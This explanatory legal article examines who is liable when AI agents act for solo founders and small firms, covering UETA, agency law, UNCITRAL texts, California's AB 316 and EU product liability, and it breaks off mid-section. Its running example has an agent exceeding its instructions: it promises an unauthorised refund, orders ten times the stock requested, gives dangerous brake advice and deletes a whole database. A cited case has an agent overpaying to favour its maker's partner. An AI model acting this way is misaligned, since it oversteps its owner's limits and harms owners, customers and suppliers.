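# Who is responsible when AI agents act for small businesses and solo founders

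## The people, companies and legal ideas involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and accounts, such as sending a message, buying stock or deleting a file, without a person approving each step. Solo founders and businesses with a handful of staff use agents for work that an employee would otherwise do, such as answering customers, reordering goods, signing up for online services or changing a live website. Some of these actions create obligations or cause damage. In the United States, the European Union and England, an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot own money or be sued, so any obligation or loss has to fall on a person or a company. It could fall on the founder, the company that built the product, the company that trained the model, or the person or company the agent dealt with.

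A simple chatbot only produces text, while an agent also carries out tasks by running a model in a loop. The model receives an instruction and writes out a next step in a fixed format, such as a request to look up an order. Ordinary software carries out that step, using a password or access key supplied by the business, and returns the result to the model, which then writes out the next step. The loop runs until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Many products let the owner require approval before steps such as a payment or deletion, so agents can be more or less autonomous. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds by itself. Its lawyers argue that such software falls under the older law of agency, contract, tort and computer access because it takes action rather than just producing content.

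### How many small firms use agents

Official statistics cover AI in general and seldom separate agents from other AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) gives a better figure for one-person businesses, based on payments by 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts. By December 2025, 15.3% of the firms without employees had paid for an AI service at least once, compared with 26.1% of those with employees. These figures exclude firms that used only free tools and include firms that paid once and then stopped.

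Survey estimates vary widely around that figure. *The Main Street AI Paradox*, from the Association for Enterprise Opportunity, reports that 8.4% of solo operators use generative AI, based on a nationally representative 2025 survey. The association supports very small businesses and paid for the AI questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that 66% of small businesses use AI. Part of the gap comes from question wording (the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks), and part probably comes from who agrees to answer. European figures are little help because Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) counts only firms with at least ten employees.

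The web-hosting company Bluehost (2026) surveyed 350 small-business owners and found that 56 of them, or 16%, had an AI agent doing real work. That share is almost certainly too high for small firms at large, because Bluehost sells AI tools to small firms and 87% of its respondents used AI, more than four times the Census rate for the smallest employers. A little under a fifth of the AI users in Bluehost's sample had an agent. If the same share of AI users had one among the one-person firms in the Chase data, roughly 3% of those firms would have an agent. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses used AI and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. That is about 5% of all businesses, a figure of the same order, though it includes chatbots that only talk.

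Three per cent of the 29.8 million US businesses without employees, a Census count cited by Fortune (2026), would still be about 900,000 businesses. Those that do use AI also seem to rely on it more. In survey results presented at the San Francisco Fed's *Small Business and AI* (2026), AI users without employees were more likely than employers to call it very important to their core goods and services. Owners are more cautious about some tasks than others, though. Those in Bluehost's survey most wanted agents for website updates and marketing, and ranked customer service and inventory lower, where a mistake most directly reaches a customer or supplier.

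### From model developer to counterparty

Several parties usually stand between an AI model and the person who receives a message or an order from it.

| Party | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Application provider | Turns a model into a product, such as a coding agent or a customer-service agent | A company selling an AI receptionist |
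| Deployer | Puts the agent to work under its own name | An online shop |
| User | Gives the agent a particular instruction | The shop's owner, typing a request |
| Counterparty | Is on the other side of what the agent does | A customer, a supplier, a payment platform |

The model developer and the application provider can be the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell finished agents as well as access to their models, so a founder who subscribes to one of those agents gets both the model and the application from one company.

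Each party in the chain usually has a contract only with the parties next to it. The founder has accepted the application provider's terms but may have no agreement with the model developer, and her customer normally has an agreement only with her shop. A customer who wants to claim against a company further up the chain therefore needs a legal ground other than contract, and the founder may too.

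In a one-person business, the deployer and the user are in practice the same person. The founder chose the product, connected it to her accounts and typed the instruction. A large company can at least separate the manager who set the permissions from the clerk who gave the order. The founder is also a counterparty, both to her own providers and to any supplier that uses an AI agent for sales.

A solo founder can also become an application provider, which is easier than it used to be. Fortune describes Dana Snyder, the only full-time employee of her company, who has no technical background. Over six months she used AI coding tools from the company Replit to build a platform that helps nonprofits set up a monthly giving programme by generating fundraising strategies and plans for writing to donors. She is Replit's customer and the nonprofits' supplier. If a platform like hers also sent the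 donor emails without anyone approving them, its owner would be selling an agent and each nonprofit would be a deployer. Complaints about wrongly sent emails would then go to the owner, just as her own complaints go to her suppliers.

The share of new US startups with a single founder also rose, from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025*. The report draws on the records of companies that use Carta's software.

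### Promises and harm

Being bound by a contract is different from owing damages for harm. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If a florist agrees to supply fifty bouquets for a wedding and delivers none, the couple can usually recover enough to put them where they would have been had the flowers arrived, such as the extra cost of buying elsewhere at short notice. Tort is the law of civil wrongs, and a claim in tort doesn't require an agreement. If the florist's van knocks down a pedestrian, he can claim even though he had no contract with the florist. His damages are meant to put him back where he was before the accident, as far as money can.

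The distinction between contract and tort matters most when someone loses money but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Under the economic loss rule, that person can usually recover the money in contract but not in tort. Someone who has no contract with the company that caused the loss may therefore have no claim, however careless the company was.

Businesses mostly make contracts through other people, and the law of agency decides when those contracts bind the business. The agent is the person who acts, the principal is the person the agent acts for, and the third party is the outsider who deals with the agent. Suppose a garage owner sends her manager to buy tyres from a wholesaler. If he buys what she told him to buy, or what a manager's job normally includes, he has actual authority and she owes the price. If she has privately told him to spend no more than £500 and he spends £2,000,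 he has exceeded her instructions, but the wholesaler does not know about the limit and has always dealt with him as the manager. She is probably still bound, because her conduct led the wholesaler to reasonably believe that he could place the order. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She can also accept an unauthorised purchase afterwards, for instance by knowingly keeping the tyres and selling them, which is called ratification.

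A human agent who exceeds his authority can be liable for the resulting loss. If the principal is not bound, the third party can claim against the agent for acting as if he had authority. If apparent authority binds the principal, she can claim her loss from the agent. Neither claim is any use against software, so the loss stays with the principal or the third party unless one of them can pass it to a company further up the supply chain.

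The word "agent" causes some confusion because it means a kind of program in computing and a person in a particular role in law. A business that uses an AI agent does not automatically have an agent in the legal sense. A court needs attribution, the legal step of treating what a system did as the act of a particular person or company, and statutes on "electronic agents" provide part of it. Baker McKenzie's lawyers turn the idea of authority into practical questions about which permissions, credentials and instructions the business gave the system, and how it presented the system to customers. They also note that few US laws or rulings so far mention AI agents explicitly.

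The usual ground of liability for harm is negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. With an AI agent, the careless party could be, for example, an owner who gave the software more access than the job needed, a provider that left out a confirmation step, or a developer that knew of a fault in its model and didn't disclose it. Negligence can be hard to prove because much of the evidence is in the records of companies that the victim never dealt with.

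Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. It applies only in particular situations, the best known being injury from a defective product, where the victim must prove the defect and the harm it caused. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongdoing because of their relationship. For example, an employer pays when her delivery driver carelessly runs someone over at work, even if she chose and trained him well. The victim still has to show that the driver did wrong, so the doctrine is hard to apply to software, where there is no employee whose conduct a court can judge.

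The party that loses a lawsuit may not be the one that bears the cost in the end. A founder who has paid a customer may try to recover the money from her application provider, but their contract may contain a liability cap, which limits how much she can get back. It may also contain an indemnity, in which she has promised to cover the provider's losses or legal costs. Whoever wins a claim also can't collect more than the defendant can pay. A one-person business can quickly become what lawyers call judgment-proof, which means it has too few assets to pay the damages.

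### The owner and her company

A founder's personal liability depends on the legal form of her business. A sole trader (a sole proprietor in the US) is legally the same person as her business. She is the principal when her agent places an order, she owes the business's debts, and a creditor who wins in court can go after her savings. If she forms a company, the law treats it as a separate person. The company is then the deployer and the principal, and it signs the contracts and owes any damages. Under limited liability, its creditors can normally reach its assets but not hers. There are exceptions, including for harm she causes by her own carelessness. If she works alone, it is hard to blame anyone else for carelessness in setting up or watching an agent.

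An owner's money is often less separate from the company's in practice than in law. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026) is based on 5,027 responses from a non-random convenience sample of firms with no paid staff except their owners. Of those in financial difficulty, 64% had used the owner's personal funds, compared with 54% of employer firms in difficulty. If a company cannot pay for its AI agent's mistake, the owner may well use her own savings before any court orders her to.

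### A running example: the bicycle-parts shop

A woman sells bicycle parts online through a limited company of which she is the only shareholder, director and worker. The company subscribes to an agent from an application provider, which built it on a model from a separate model developer. She has connected the agent to the shop's inbox, its account with a parts supplier and its order database. The agent can write to customers, buy stock and edit records without her approval. Over one season four things go wrong, and she learns of each only afterwards.

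- **The refund.** The shop's published policy allows refunds on unused parts within 30 days. A customer writes in about a chain that he fitted two months earlier. The agent's reply promises him his money back in full.
- **The brake order.** She tells the agent to reorder 100 brake sets, the quantity she usually buys. It orders 1,000. The supplier's system accepts the order automatically, and the supplier ships the goods.
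- **The injury.** A customer asks how to fit a set of brakes he has bought from the shop. The agent sends him wrong instructions and he follows them. The brakes fail on a hill, and he falls and breaks his wrist.
- **The deleted database.** She asks the agent to clear out duplicate customer records. It deletes the whole order database, including orders that customers have paid for and not yet received. Her latest backup is three weeks old.

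## Statutes and agency law on commitments made by an AI agent

A contract normally requires one side to make an offer and the other to accept it, and both must appear to mean it. When the bicycle-parts shop's agent ordered 1,000 brake sets instead of 100 and the supplier's system confirmed the order, no person on either side intended to make that contract. American lawmakers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, because companies' computers were already ordering stock from each other in the 1990s.

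### How an order placed by software binds its owner

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the US law firm Proskauer. UETA applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from how they behaved.

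UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person reviewing what it does. An online bookshop's checkout page met that definition in 1999, and so does an AI agent with access to a purchasing account.

A court would first consider whether software can make a contract. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form one even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a person, such as a customer who writes to the shop. The drafters explained in their official comments that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. So the founder can't avoid the brake order just because she knew nothing about it.

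The court would then have to decide whose order it was. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", but that doesn't settle whether a program's act counts as its owner's. The drafters explain in a comment that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, which they describe as her tool. Their example is a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters, which sends a purchase order in its owner's name.

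Comments guide courts but are not part of the enacted law, and that example concerns an order inside the parameters. The founder could argue that an order for ten times what she asked for fell outside those parameters and so was not her act. She would probably lose, because the drafters also wrote that a machine's actions bind the people who program and use it, even if no one reviewed the transaction. She would have a much better case if a stranger had broken into her supplier account. Passwords and access keys are evidence of who acted, and here the agent used a key she had given it.

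Even when the order is attributed to her, its effect still depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties (section 9), and ordinary contract law determines its terms (section 14). UETA's drafters wanted to remove objections to electronic form and otherwise change as little as possible.

In 2000, Congress passed a federal counterpart to UETA for interstate and foreign commerce, the E-SIGN Act, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A state can replace the Act's general rule by enacting UETA. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act defines an electronic agent in almost the same words as UETA but contains no test for when an action is legally attributable. A court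 therefore has to find the test in state law, which in most states means section 9 of UETA and its comment.

England has no equivalent statute. Its courts would probably reach a similar result by applying the ordinary rule that an order means what a reasonable supplier would have taken it to mean, even if the buyer wanted something else. In the European Union, contract formation is mostly a matter of national law.

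### Why a program is not an agent in law

On the orthodox view, agency law does not apply to software. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes the case law as rules. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so. The agent must then be loyal to her and follow her lawful instructions.

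Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* why a program can't be a legal agent. An agent has to be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations, and a program can do neither. She therefore treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own ends instead of doing his job, which lawyers call a "frolic of his own". DeMott rejects the comparison between such an employee and malfunctioning software. Under agency law, a program that malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user foresaw has the same consequences for the user as any other faulty instrument.

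DeMott and the drafters of UETA were writing about programs that worked within fixed constraints. The drafters expected this to change. They wrote in a comment that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A founder could build an argument on that comment, since nobody can list in advance everything that a current AI agent might do. But DeMott called a program an instrument because it can't hold rights or owe duties, which is equally true of an AI agent.

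### What happens if a court uses agency rules anyway

A court might still borrow from agency law, because its rules on authority cover cases where someone was told to do one thing and did another.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. Software has no beliefs that a court could examine, so the nearest substitute is what a sensible human assistant would have understood. This standard can leave an agent considerable discretion. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He picks a courier that charges $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. He probably had authority to do so, because the job was urgent and nobody had told him which service to use. An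 instruction to "restock brakes for the spring" might leave an AI agent similar discretion over the quantity, whereas "reorder 100" specifies it.

The supplier would therefore have to rely on apparent authority, which requires that something the shop did led the supplier to reasonably believe the agent was authorized. DeMott discusses two cases with opposite outcomes. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man bought old railcars for scrap with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, where the man had an email address but was not employed. The court found no apparent authority, because otherwise every employee with a company email address, down to the night watchman, could make the same contracts as the president.

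In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company told its agent to hire singers for promotional recitals only if their pay depended on the takings. He hired them on the usual terms, with guaranteed pay. The company had to honour his promises because the singers had no reason to suspect that his authority was so limited.

The brake order is closer to *Kidd*. The shop opened a trading account, gave the agent access to it and presumably paid for earlier orders. The limit of 100 was a private instruction, like the record company's. But the supplier knew how much the shop usually bought. It could reasonably believe that the owner had approved an order for 150 sets, but an order for 1,000 from a one-woman shop should perhaps have prompted a phone call, in which case the founder would not be liable.

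The supplier's system also accepted the order by itself, so no one there held any belief about the agent's authority. If a court required a human belief, apparent authority could never arise between two programs, and a supplier with an automated system could enforce only the orders that the buyer had actually authorised. That would defeat much of the purpose of section 14. A court would more likely ask what a reasonable supplier would have believed if someone had looked at the order.

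If the brake sets cost £20 each, the extra 900 cost £18,000. The AI agent can't pay for them, so either the shop or the supplier must bear that loss at first.

The founder can also become bound by the whole £20,000 order if she ratifies it afterwards, and selling 300 of the brake sets would probably be enough to do that. She can't ratify only part of a transaction, so she can't keep 100 sets and return 900 unless the supplier agrees. Strictly, ratification makes no sense if the AI agent is a tool, because a tool's acts are its owner's from the beginning. Even on that theory, she could lose the right to cancel for mistake by selling the stock. Either way, she should tell the supplier at once and leave the boxes sealed.

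Some owners accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools for customer service and honoured the wrong prices the tools had quoted. He also kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### Whose mistake the error rules cover

If the order counts as the shop's own, the founder's main hope is the law of mistake. The comment on section 10 of UETA gives an example with nearly the same numbers as the brake order. A buyer wants 100 widgets, but the seller receives an order for 1,000, either because the buyer's computer changed the figure or because the buyer mistyped it.

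Section 10 gives the buyer two special grounds for canceling. The first applies if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation code for large orders. The buyer can cancel if the buyer followed the procedure, the seller did not, and the procedure would have caught the error. Most small shops probably have no such agreement with their suppliers.

The second way to cancel is for an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. The individual can cancel if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, but must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. If the founder had typed an extra zero herself on a supplier's website with no confirmation page, she might have qualified. This is uncertain because she was buying for her company,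 and section 10, unlike section 14, does not expressly refer to an individual who acts for another person.

The individual's rule does not help when the AI agent itself makes the error. The drafters wrote that the rule covers only human errors, and that an error by an electronic agent is a "system error", to which the agreed procedure or the general law of mistake applies. She might reply that she gave the right number and her system changed it, as in the widget example. That would make it a "change" rather than an "error", but the general law would still apply, because no individual made a mistake in dealing with the supplier's software.

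The drafters did this deliberately. They wanted businesses that automate their dealings to build in safeguards for the people on the other side, and excusing those businesses from their own software's errors would have weakened that incentive. The same rule applies against the founder when she is the seller. If a customer orders ten chains from her agent when he meant to order one, and the agent gives him no chance to correct the mistake, he can cancel. Her terms of sale can't take that right away.

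Under the general American law of mistake, a buyer who alone was mistaken can cancel if three conditions are met. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the deal and make the deal materially worse for her. She must not bear the risk of the mistake. And either the seller had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The first condition is fairly easy to meet here, because she believed the order was for 100 sets when it went out.

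It is harder to say whether the buyer bears the risk of the mistake. The supplier's terms may make customers responsible for every order placed through their accounts. Even if they don't, a court could decide that someone who lets software buy stock unsupervised has accepted the risk that it will buy too much. The UETA comments tend to support that view, since they describe the user of a tool as generally responsible for its results. But the drafters would have had little reason to leave system errors to the law of mistake unless they expected automated buyers to win some of these cases.

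Most cases would then probably depend on what the supplier had reason to know. The founder's position is strong if she has ordered about 100 sets every few months for years, or if a warehouse worker remarked on the size of the order before it shipped. It is stronger still if she emails the supplier before the goods ship, because cancelling then costs the supplier little. With a new account and no order history, 1,000 sets might look like an ordinary order from a growing business. An error in quantity is also harder to spot than many errors in price, such as a £900 bicycle listed at £9, because a wholesaler has both large and small customers.

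English law is, if anything, stricter. A buyer who is mistaken about the terms can normally get out of the contract only if the seller knew of the mistake, or perhaps ought to have known. When both sides use software, a court must also decide whose knowledge counts, as Singapore's highest court had to in *Quoine v B2C2*.

### The UN rules on unexpected actions

The older of two international texts has the same gap. The Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (United Nations, 2005), which came into force in 2013, sets rules for business contracts between parties in different countries. Under the Convention, a contract made by automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The Convention also allows an input error to be withdrawn, but only if a human made it. It is slightly more generous than UETA because it expressly covers a person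 who was acting for a company.

A newer text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it. It was written with AI in mind and expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output a user can't fully predict. The guide also notes that businesses now rely on systems that other companies run.

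Under Article 7, an action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. According to the guide, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Here these factors favor attributing the action to the shop rather than the application provider, although the provider may have controlled some of the settings. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. Other law governs any claim the shop may have against its provider.

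Article 8 then offers the user a possible escape, and it is the only provision in these texts written for the software's own surprises. The other party may not rely on an action if two things are true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The first test is objective and depends on what a business in the shop's position could have expected, so the founder's own surprise proves little. A supplier might argue that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, and that the provider's terms warned of this. If courts accepted that argument in general form, the article would be meaningless, because users of non-deterministic systems always know that something could go wrong. Under the guide, the test applies to the particular action in its circumstances, and few owners who ask for 100 sets expect to receive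 1,000. The order history, the packing staff and the missing phone call are relevant again under the second test.

| Rule | Whose error it covers | When the party can escape | Can a contract exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10(1) | Human or machine, on either side | Only the other side failed to follow an agreed check that would have caught the error | Yes |
| UETA, section 10(2) | An individual dealing with the other side's software | The software gave no chance to correct the error; the individual reported it promptly and had no benefit | No |
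| UETA, section 10(3) | All other errors | The general law of mistake allows it | No, but a contract can put the risk of a mistake on one side |
| United Nations Convention, article 14 | A human being's input error, including one made for a company | Much as in UETA, section 10(2) | Yes |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, article 8 | An unexpected action by the user's own software | The user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known | Yes |

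Under article 8, unlike under the American law of mistake, the founder does not have to argue separately about who accepted the risk. But the founder can lose article 8's protection more easily. UNCITRAL's members disagreed about whether they needed such a rule, so they let countries adopt the Model Law without it. Where the rule does apply, a supplier can exclude it in its standard terms.

Better contract terms could help. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of clauses that businesses could copy, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved it. A solo founder can seldom insist on such clauses because she usually buys on the supplier's terms.

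### Tool, legal agent or person

Some scholars think the tool theory was made for earlier machines and no longer fits current ones. Its advantage is that the supplier always knows whom to claim against, and the business that saves time by using an agent also pays for its errors. Its weakness is that it treats an order nobody chose as if the founder had typed it. Any relief from an unfair result then has to come from the law of mistake, which is awkward to apply because it depends on what people believed, and no people were involved.

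Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for an alternative to tool theory in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would let a program count as a legal agent with a defined authority. A contract would bind the user only if it fell within that authority or the other side had good reason to believe it did. This would help the founder somewhat, because the supplier would normally have to prove authority, whereas under tool theory she has to prove a mistake to escape the contract.

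One objection to treating software as a legal agent is that it owes no duties and can't be sued. If an order turned out to be unauthorised, the supplier would have nobody to claim against. The founder also couldn't sue the agent for disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did that would be disloyal and could owe the principal money. The user of an AI agent has to find a claim against the company behind it, whose terms may rule one out.

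Existing law gives defenders of the agency approach a partial answer. DeMott notes that a minor can act as an agent and bind an adult principal to a deal that would not bind the minor if he made it for himself. So agency law already accepts some agents who are hardly worth suing. But a minor can understand an instruction and agree to follow it, and he can be blamed if he is disloyal. The comparison shows only that an agent need not be able to make the contract for himself, which is less than Chopra and White need to show.

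Another reply is that the software itself does not have to owe the duty. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Desai and Riedl discuss, would judge AI programs by objective standards of conduct and hold the people behind them responsible. That works, but if a person or company is liable for everything the program does wrong, calling it an agent rather than a tool adds little.

Desai and Riedl use agency law only as an analogy. They treat it as a list of problems for engineers to solve in software, such as how to limit an agent's authority. An AI agent usually acts through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests from other programs. If the supplier's API had refused orders above 200 sets from the shop's account, the order for 1,000 would not have gone through. A limit that the supplier could see would also help the shop in court, since the supplier could not reasonably believe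 that the agent had authority to exceed it.

Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify the problems with AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work on systems that make decisions very fast and in ways nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reply that software can be easier to monitor than a human. Their argument is stronger for the brake order, because a cap on quantity works however obscure the agent's reasoning was. But a cap does little for a promise in an email, where there is no quantity to limit, and the founder has to think of setting it beforehand.

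Legal personhood would directly address the objection about duties. Chopra and White expected the law to move toward it as programs became more independent. A limited form would let an AI agent own assets, make contracts and be sued over them, without giving it the rights of a human being. The law already gives companies a similar status for purely practical reasons.

Desai and Riedl oppose legal personhood for AI agents because it could shield the people behind the software from liability. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. If the shop's agent were a legal person with only £1,000, the supplier that shipped £20,000 worth of brakes could recover just a twentieth of the price. After that loss, the supplier would probably refuse to deal with AI agents unless their owners guaranteed the orders,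 and the founder would then owe the money under her guarantee.

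## Statutes and tort law on harm caused by an AI agent

The dispute over the brake order was between two businesses that had, or seemed to have, a contract. The cyclist who broke his wrist could sue more parties, because a tort claim does not depend on a contract. He could claim that the shop was careless, that it is liable for its agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, or that the companies behind the agent supplied a defective product. The founder could try some of the same claims over her deleted database, but she has much less legal protection.

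### Carelessness by the business that used the agent

The cyclist's most obvious claim against the shop is for negligence. Under California's general rule, which is typical, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this rule in an analysis of the state's AI bill.

The shop almost certainly owed him a duty of care, since anyone who explains how to fit a brake can foresee an injury if the explanation is wrong. The dispute would be about what the founder did before the agent sent its reply. Working alone doesn't excuse a lapse, because she is held to the standard of a reasonable business giving the same kind of advice. She could easily have told the agent to send customers the brake maker's manual and not to answer fitting questions.

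Suppose instead that she had tested the agent on fifty fitting questions, checked the answers against the manuals and found no errors. A court might then decide that she had been careful enough, in which case the negligence claim against the shop would fail even though the instructions were dangerous.

The cyclist must also prove that the instructions caused the brakes to fail, rather than something else, such as a worn cable. The chat log at least gives him better evidence of what the shop told him than a conversation at the counter would.

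England has no statute on harm caused by AI. The fullest guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of judges, barristers and academics. The statement covers only unintended harm. It does not bind the courts, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

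*AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the UKJT sees no conceptual reason why ordinary negligence law can't deal with AI. The UKJT accepts that opaque software makes causation harder to prove, but thinks courts have handled equally hard problems elsewhere. Normally a victim must show that they wouldn't have been injured if the defendant had taken proper care. But when several careless parties contributed to a single harm, and none of their contributions was necessary or sufficient to cause it, it may be enough to show that the defendant "materially contributed to the damage". Courts already use this rule for some industrial diseases, and the UKJT thinks they could extend it to AI.

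A victim's own carelessness reduces his damages. The UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route even though he knows it is hazardous and that he could avoid the hazards. The cyclist would probably also lose part of his damages if he squeezed the brake lever before setting off, felt it go slack and rode down the hill anyway.

He could also bring a negligence claim against the companies that supplied the agent and its underlying model. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UKJT considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That seems to favour claims against model developers, but the UKJT also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. A company that trains a model for millions of uses may never have considered bicycle brakes. He would have a better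 claim against the application provider, which sold the agent to online shops and could easily have predicted that their customers would ask how to fit things.

### California's bar on blaming the software

Since 1 January 2026, a founder sued in California cannot argue that her agent caused an injury by itself, even if she tested it carefully. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, added this rule to the state's Civil Code. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, no defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the shop as well as both companies behind the agent.

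The bar creates no new liability, and the cyclist still has to prove negligence or a defective product. Defendants keep their other defences and can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including the victim, was partly at fault.

Foreseeability is an awkward exception because "the AI did something nobody could have predicted" is close to "the AI did it autonomously". The difference is that foreseeability depends on what the defendant could have expected. The founder would need to show that a reasonable shop owner, knowing what she knew, would not have expected the agent to give dangerous fitting advice. Showing that nobody told it to would not be enough. The law firm Baker Botts calls the bar on the autonomy defense "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, and the technology lobby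 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

### Treating the agent like an employee

The cyclist could argue that the shop is liable for harm caused by its agent, as it would be for harm caused by a careless employee. He would then not have to prove that the founder herself was careless.

In England, a claim that a business is vicariously liable for its AI agent would probably fail. The UKJT reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another person who is liable in his own right, and an AI system is not a person. A business is still vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but that doesn't help someone suing a founder with no employees. American law starts from the same idea about vicarious liability. Baker McKenzie's lawyers think the doctrine also supports holding the business responsible, but they are arguing by analogy. In *Mobley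 v. Workday*, an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that a software company was its customers' agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not the software itself.

The case for extending the doctrine is that a business should not escape liability by replacing an assistant with software. The main objection is that a court would need some standard for judging the software's conduct. The human standard would work well enough for customer advice. Sending those instructions was careless if it would have been careless for an assistant to send them. The standard is much less clear for software that does something no employee could do, such as repricing ten thousand products every minute.

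English law already has a partial substitute for vicarious liability. Some duties are "non-delegable", so whoever owes one remains responsible even if they carefully chose someone else to do the work. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UKJT concludes that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes harm that the party had a duty to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. A founder who hires her first mechanic owes him the employer's duty, but a shop that only sells brakes probably does not owe its customers such a strict duty.

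### The EU's new product liability rules

A product liability claim avoids the question of whether anyone was careless. In the EU the governing text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to products from before that date. (The wording leaves products launched on the day itself in some doubt, although a recital suggests that the new rules cover them.)

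Many agents now in use were on the market before then. A later update can bring one under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification", which makes the agent a new product from the day of the update. Where safety regulation sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee; and
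- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Replacing an agent's underlying model with a newer one could meet both conditions. A provider that had planned for such replacements in its risk assessment would argue that the change did not meet the first condition.

#### When software is defective

The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software.

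Information is not a product, however, which could weaken the cyclist's claim. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The application provider could argue that fitting instructions are also just information. The cyclist would reply that his complaint is about the software, which composed a dangerous answer to his particular question. He has the better argument, because the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs, but no court has had the chance to decide the point under the new rules.

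A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So a notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes would not by itself protect the provider. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

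#### Who counts as a manufacturer

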